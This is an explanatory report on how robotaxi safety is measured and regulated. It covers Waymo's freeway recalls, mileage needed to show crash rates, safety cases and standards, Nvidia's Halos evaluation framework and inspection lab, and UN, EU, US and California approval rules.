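The problem came back in the autumn. Waymo counted eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California barred the company from its freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. It issued another recall the same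 day because its cars didn't reliably stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to.

For now, Waymo's remedy for the freeway fault is to keep its cars off freeways. This sets the first factor in the exposure formula to zero, because Waymo couldn't yet make the second small enough. An earlier recall, over flooded lanes, also began with a restriction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car might slow down for deep water on faster roads but not stop.

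None of the eleven freeway incidents caused a collision, so they would not appear in a crash count. Waymo's comparison also excludes them because it covers only surface streets. Waymo's cars can therefore be much safer than human drivers on city streets and still endanger a road crew on Highway 101, and a company that publishes only crash rates would not disclose that danger.

### No driverless record for Nvidia's software

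Nvidia's own driving software appears to have no comparable public record. Uber's DRIVE AV fleet hasn't launched yet, and there is no published count of driverless miles or crashes from which to calculate a rate. Miles that other companies' software drives on Nvidia chips can't provide that rate, and neither can miles in the Mercedes CLA, where a human driver can prevent a crash that the software was about to cause. Supervised miles are useful for measuring exposure and finding unusual events, but their crash rate reflects the driver and the software together.

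Suppose Nvidia and Uber started with 100 driverless cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year. The table applies the rule of three to Waymo's human baseline for injuries and airbag deployments, and to the national rate for deaths.

| To show a rate below the human one for | Miles needed without an event | Time with 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.8 million | 2 months |
| Airbag deployment | 1.9 million | 4–5 months |
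| Serious injury or death | 14 million | 3 years |
| Death | 273 million | 55 years |

The first two rows are realistic goals for a first year, though luck plays a part. Even a fleet as safe as Waymo's would average 0.5 injury crashes in 0.8 million miles, including those that were other drivers' fault, so it would have about a 40% chance of missing the first target. If it missed, it would have to keep driving and compare crash rates instead.

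A low injury rate would be encouraging, but it wouldn't establish a low death rate. Human drivers have many minor crashes for each fatal one, and software may have a different ratio. For example, a car that brakes perfectly for everything it detects, but not at all for what it misses, would have few minor crashes, and a high share of its crashes would be fatal.

Outsiders could track such a fleet's crash rate only if its operator chose to share the necessary data. American companies must report their robotaxis' crashes to the regulator, but not how many miles the cars drove or whether a human was driving. IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate any other company's crash rate.

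## What regulators and safety assessors accept from simulation

A robotaxi company needs permission to carry passengers long before its fleet has driven enough to measure a crash rate. Regulators and assessors therefore increasingly want a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Simulation can supply much of the evidence, but the company also has to explain why simulator results would hold on real streets.

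### One branch of a safety case

A safety case is a tree of claims. The top claim is that the robotaxi poses no unreasonable risk within its operational design domain, and each branch covers one source of danger, such as pedestrians who emerge from behind parked or stopped vehicles. Suppose the company claims that its car hits such a pedestrian in at most 1 of 2,500 encounters, by day and by night, on Los Angeles streets with speed limits up to 50 kilometres an hour. At 50 encounters per million miles, that is at most one collision per 50 million miles.

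The company next needs scenarios that cover the claim. Fleet recordings can provide the speed of the car, the distance at which the pedestrian comes into view, her height and the light. Some combinations leave the car too little room to stop. A car travelling at 10 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 8 metres per second squared, needs 9.3 metres to stop. If the pedestrian appears 6 metres ahead, the car can stop in time only if it has already slowed to 7.7 metres per second. The scenarios must start well before the car reaches the van, because a test that starts when the pedestrian appears can't show whether the car slows down early.

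The company then simulates encounters in the proportions that occur on the road. By the rule of three, 7,500 encounters without a collision would support the claim only if the simulator is credible for this kind of scene, which paired track tests can check. If the simulator reproduces only half of the track collisions and adds no false ones, the same 7,500 runs support a limit of 1 in 1,250, which is too weak to support the claim.

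The track tests also exercise the real brakes, sensors and computer. Supervised driving in Los Angeles shows whether 50 encounters per million miles was a good estimate. After the launch, the company keeps counting encounters, near misses and hard braking.

| Piece of the branch | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| Claim with a limit and a domain | nobody can decide whether the results are good enough |
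| Scenarios that match the domain | passes with adults at noon don't cover a child at dusk |
| Simulated results | a few dozen track runs can't support a limit of 1 in 2,500 |
| Credibility of the simulator | the car may have passed because the courier was too easy to see |
| Track and road tests | a slow computer or weak brakes go unnoticed |
| Monitoring in service | the case becomes outdated after a software update or a move to a new district |

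### What ISO 21448 and UL 4600 add

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, helps with the second row. It requires the developer to search for triggering conditions, such as low sun behind the courier or a large box that hides her outline. The standard classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless, and the developer has to shrink both hazardous groups. Simulation works well on the known hazards, but developers mostly have to find the unknown ones through road driving, crash databases and brainstorming.

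UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the whole safety argument. It has long lists of the topics a safety case must address and of the mistakes that weaken it. It also requires independent assessment, and indicators that warn the company when an assumption no longer holds. An assessor using the standard might ask where the figure of 50 encounters came from and how the company would notice if it rose to 150.

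Neither standard sets an acceptable crash rate or a minimum simulator accuracy, so two companies can follow both and still disagree about how much evidence is enough.

### Nvidia's recipe for the evidence

Nvidia published its own method in June 2026 in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues. The method starts from a target of at most one fatality in 10 million to 100 million hours of driving, about a tenth of the human rate.

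Their sample requirements are much looser because each covers one kind of fault. The Level 4 requirement allows one camera error relevant to lane changes every 10,000 hours. To stay within one death per 10 million hours, at most one in 1,000 of those errors could be fatal, even if nothing else caused a death. The safety case would have to show separately that so few of them are fatal.

Under the framework, the choice of simulator depends on the claim being tested. To find needless emergency braking, developers can replay recorded sensor data, since the decision to brake is itself the failure, whatever happens next. Testing turns across traffic at a junction needs closed-loop simulation with realistic images. Automated programs then search the results for failures. Nvidia sets them to flag too much rather than miss failures, and people weed out the false alarms.

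A good average safety record isn't enough either. Topan and colleagues cite an example from the safety researcher Philip Koopman, in which a car is safer than human drivers overall but most of its crashes involve pedestrians in high-visibility vests. A regulator might reject such a car, but its overall collision rate wouldn't show the problem.

Nvidia's engineers check a simulator by rerunning a real drive in it with the same vehicle, software and sensor inputs, much as Li Auto does. This is a sensible routine test, but it covers only drives that happened. The main reason to use NuRec is to change those drives, for example by making the courier step out a second earlier, and then there is no real drive to compare with. If "the same sensor inputs" means the recorded images, the check also doesn't test NuRec's rendering. Staged track tests would fill both gaps.

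### Halos SAFE and its partners

On 21 October 2026, at GTC in Berlin, Nvidia announced Halos SAFE, which connects simulation, software and hardware tests, road trials and fleet monitoring. Potter reports that these share scenarios and performance targets, so that a regulator can trace evidence to a specific test.

Using the same scenario in every test would help developers trace the cause of differences between results. Suppose the car stops 2 metres from the courier in a data-centre simulation, 0.5 metres from her on a rig with the real Thor computer, and 0.4 metres from a dummy on the track. The largest change comes with the real computer, so the developer should look at timing first. If each team had used its own version of the scene, the developer couldn't tell whether the computer or the scene caused the change.

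dSPACE, IVEX and TÜV Rheinland worked on the evaluation process, according to 凤凰网. The published accounts don't describe each company's role, but their usual business suggests it. dSPACE sells the rigs for hardware tests. IVEX, a Belgian company, makes software that finds and analyses risky moments in driving data. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing organisation, assesses products and processes against standards. Potter also includes Volvo Cars, Mercedes-Benz, Jaguar Land Rover and the simulation companies AVL and Synopsys in the wider group.

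Halos SAFE has almost the same scope as the June framework and may be its next version, though neither Potter nor 凤凰网 mentions the older name. A framework of this kind organises a carmaker's evidence, which can be well organised and still weak.

TÜV Rheinland has also assessed Nvidia's Level 4 system on Hyperion 10. Topan and colleagues write that the assessment covered safety management planning and testing strategy. It is evidence that Nvidia has a competent plan, but it doesn't show that the car brakes when it should. Nvidia mentions another TÜV Rheinland assessment, which checked DRIVE AV against UN requirements for complex electronic systems. That is also narrower than a judgement on how the car drives.

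### What the Halos inspection lab certifies

Nvidia also runs the Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab, which examines how partners' products integrate with Nvidia's. For example, a lidar maker can have the lab check whether its sensor meets the assumptions behind Hyperion.

ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) classifies Nvidia's lab as a "Type C (second party)" inspection body. According to Accredia, the Italian accreditation body, Type A bodies are fully independent of what they inspect, while Type B and Type C bodies can belong to a company that designs or sells such products, and a Type C body doesn't have to be a separate unit. European Accreditation (2022) confirms that a Type C body may be part of a company that designs similar items. Nvidia's lab therefore breaks no rule, but its type is the least independent of the three.

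That label may change if the lab renews its certificate, which expires on 2 January 2027. According to iTeh Standards' *FprEN ISO/IEC 17020*, the 2025 edition of the inspection standard merges Types B and C into "non-A".

The lab inspects by reviewing documents. For hardware, software and hazards that arise without a malfunction, its inspectors compare a partner's documents with Nvidia's safety manuals and requirements, which Nvidia derived from the ISO standards. For AI safety and UN regulations, they compare the documents with the published texts. The lab's June 2025 scope lists six UN regulations, on subjects such as steering, braking and cybersecurity, but not the new regulation for driverless cars.

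This kind of inspection can catch serious mistakes, such as a sensor that reports its own failure too late for Thor to react. But the accredited scope includes neither real nor simulated test drives, so the lab's certificate doesn't establish that a robotaxi is safe. ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) describes the inspection as "a foundation for future certification activities". The accreditation covers the lab's competence, consistency and impartiality, not the products it inspects.

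### Nvidia as supplier and assessor

A carmaker can now get its chip, driving model, simulator, assessment method and inspection from Nvidia. Training and testing may then share the simulator's errors, and an assessment method built around the same tools may not reveal them.

The other risk is commercial, because Nvidia earns money when its partners' cars reach the market. If Nvidia's tools become the usual route to certification, a manufacturer that wants to change chips may have to redo much of its safety case. Liang (2026), in *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway*, sees Nvidia pursuing that position in robotics. Deepu Talla, the company's robotics chief, said at a trade show in June that 18,600 engineer-years of work went into the safety architecture that Nvidia is transferring from cars to robots.

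Nvidia can point to outside bodies that take part in the lab's programme. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Halos for Robotics to improve robot AI compute and safety* lists TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD, UL Solutions, exida and SGS among the programme's more than 40 companies. TÜV SÜD also certified Nvidia's operating system and inspected the Thor chip.

The safety evidence is good for the chip and the operating system, which an outside organisation assessed against a standard that Nvidia doesn't control. It is weaker for the simulator. TÜV Rheinland helped develop the Halos SAFE process, so it isn't a fully independent judge of it, and no outside body appears to have published an assessment of NuRec's accuracy.

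Topan and colleagues describe a standard interface in Nvidia's design that lets a developer replace the simulator without changing the rest of the process. An assessor could choose courier scenes that Nvidia and the carmaker haven't seen, run half of them in another company's simulator, and stage a few on a track. If the results agreed, it would matter much less who made the tools.

### The rules in December 2026

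| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Role of simulation |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | adopted, not yet in force | one of three kinds of test, with proof of credibility |
| UN Global Technical Regulation | adopted, needs national rules to take effect | the same three kinds, with the limits of each simulator on record |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | in force, last amended in March 2026 | allowed after a credibility assessment, alongside track tests |
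| US federal rules | no approval of driving software before use | left to the company |
| California permits | in force | supports what the company certifies, but doesn't replace road testing |

### Two UN texts

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation has two texts, one for each of two treaties. Under the older treaty, an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale, and other participating countries recognise the approval. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the text for this treaty as number 185. The second text, a Global Technical Regulation, is for countries that write their own rules, including the United States.

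The second text took about ten years to draft. It relies on a safety case instead of a single performance figure, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) by the American law firm Sidley. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) says the manufacturer needs a safety management system, virtual, track and road tests, and monitoring after launch. A late amendment on GlobalAutoRegs would also require the manufacturer to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain. For NuRec, that document would have to mention that the tool produces no radar signals and that its images get worse away from the recorded path.

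Topan and colleagues have arranged Nvidia's evidence to fit the UN rules. It starts with the purpose of the simulation, followed by records of data and versions, checks for programming errors, and comparisons with real tests, including the remaining uncertainty. It ends with a judgement on whether the tools suit the purpose. Nvidia intends to supply manuals that cover this for the whole framework and for individual tools, which would save carmakers a lot of work. A carmaker would still have to show that the comparisons hold for its own cameras and software.

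The United States, China, the EU, Japan and Britain backed the first global rules for self-driving cars, which a UN official expects to enter into force in January 2027 (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). The advocacy director of the FIA, the motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology" (FIA, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

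UN experts also want to allow virtual testing under other vehicle rules, and at a workshop in May most of them preferred to base this on the text on driverless vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the points they still need to agree on. Until they do, each approval authority has to decide for itself whether an error of 20 centimetres is acceptable.

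### How the EU checks a simulator

The EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets detailed rules for driverless vehicles that operate in a predefined area, run on a fixed route, or park themselves in a car park. It defines a risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service.

An authority assesses a simulator on five properties: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and its domain. The assessment sets an "envelope" within which the manufacturer may use the simulator. For example, the envelope could cover cut-ins on a dry motorway but not couriers in heavy rain.

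Several of the detailed requirements would affect a NuRec user directly:

- The manufacturer must keep every simulator version that produced data for certification. NuRec's frequent updates would make this a regular task.
- If a simulation has random elements, the manufacturer must measure how much the results vary and be able to repeat a run exactly.
- A manufacturer that relies on another company's product must explain why it trusts that product. "Nvidia made it" is unlikely to satisfy a careful authority.
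- The manufacturer must justify the difference it tolerates between simulated and real results.

The regulation sets no number for that tolerance, so the manufacturer proposes one and the authority judges it. One clause also requires enough validation scenarios for the simulator to perform "in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". A company can make this plausible, but it can't prove it for scenarios it hasn't validated.

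Carmakers can't replace the required track tests with simulation. In one of these tests, for cars that use parking facilities, a pedestrian dummy emerges from behind an obstruction at 5 kilometres an hour. In another, the car ahead swerves and reveals a pedestrian standing in the lane. The authority also checks that the car doesn't brake harder than 5 metres per second squared for something it could drive over, such as a manhole lid. 凤凰网 reports that Nvidia expects a data pipeline led by Porsche to remove up to 90% of repeated vehicle tests. That may be realistic for development, but it doesn't exempt a carmaker from the required tests.

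The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that it removed the limit on vehicle numbers for automated parking. The EU's small-series limit of 1,500 cars of one type a year appears to remain for robotaxis. Under that limit, Bolt would need almost 17 years to register 25,000 Lucid cars of a single type, so its plan depends on a further change in the law or on approval under the new UN regulation. Each member state can also still regulate the robotaxi service itself.

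### Federal rules in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars. Federal safety standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but no federal authority tests the driving software before a car goes into service. The regulator, NHTSA, acts afterwards through investigations and recalls, such as those involving Waymo's cars.

The American vote for the UN text commits the government to consider the text under its own rule-making procedure, but not to adopt it. For now, a company whose cars have ordinary steering wheels and pedals can still put them on the road without submitting a safety case or a simulator assessment to the federal government, and the states decide whether it may operate.

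### California's permits and the planned launch

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a robotaxi company's cars may drive, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge fares. Under the programme that the CPUC created in 2020 and began to review in 2025, the permits combine as follows.

| Service | DMV permit | CPUC permit | Fares |
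|---|---|---|---|
| Rides with a safety driver | testing with a driver | drivered pilot | no |
| Rides without a driver | driverless testing | driverless pilot | no |
| Paid rides with a safety driver | deployment | drivered deployment | yes |
| Paid rides without a driver | deployment | driverless deployment | yes |

For driverless testing in California, the company certifies that it has tested the cars under controlled conditions that resemble the intended operating domain. It also needs a link to a remote operator and a plan for dealing with the police. Simulation can help the company decide whether to sign the certification, but the state has no detailed equivalent of the EU's assessment of simulators.

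In April 2025 the DMV proposed requiring a safety case and at least 50,000 test miles at each stage for cars. If that minimum applies to DRIVE AV, it would be easy to meet, since ten cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in 50 days. Finding and fixing faults between stages will probably take much longer, as will the agencies' reviews.

NVIDIA (2026) plans a launch with Uber in the first half of 2027. Free rides with a safety driver would arguably count as that launch, and they need only the permits in the first row. Nvidia already had the DMV's permit for testing with a driver by 2025. Paid driverless rides by June 2027 would require the permits in the last row, normally after a period of driverless testing. Given Nuro's pace, an on-time launch is more likely to offer free or supervised rides.

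In California, companies can also charge fares sooner by using cars with driver assistance and a human driver who remains responsible. The state doesn't treat these cars as autonomous, and Tesla has used this rule to offer paid rides in the Bay Area with employees at the wheel. Uber could do the same with a supervised version of Nvidia's software and call that a launch too. Passengers and cities would therefore need to check the fleet's permits to know which kind of service it is.

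The partners also have to decide who applies for each permit. The DMV deals with the company that builds the car or installs the driving system, while the CPUC deals with the company that carries passengers. For this fleet, Nvidia, a carmaker and Uber may each hold part of the evidence, and someone has to combine it into one safety case and keep it current.

California can also withdraw permission. In October 2023 the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The DMV also accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging.
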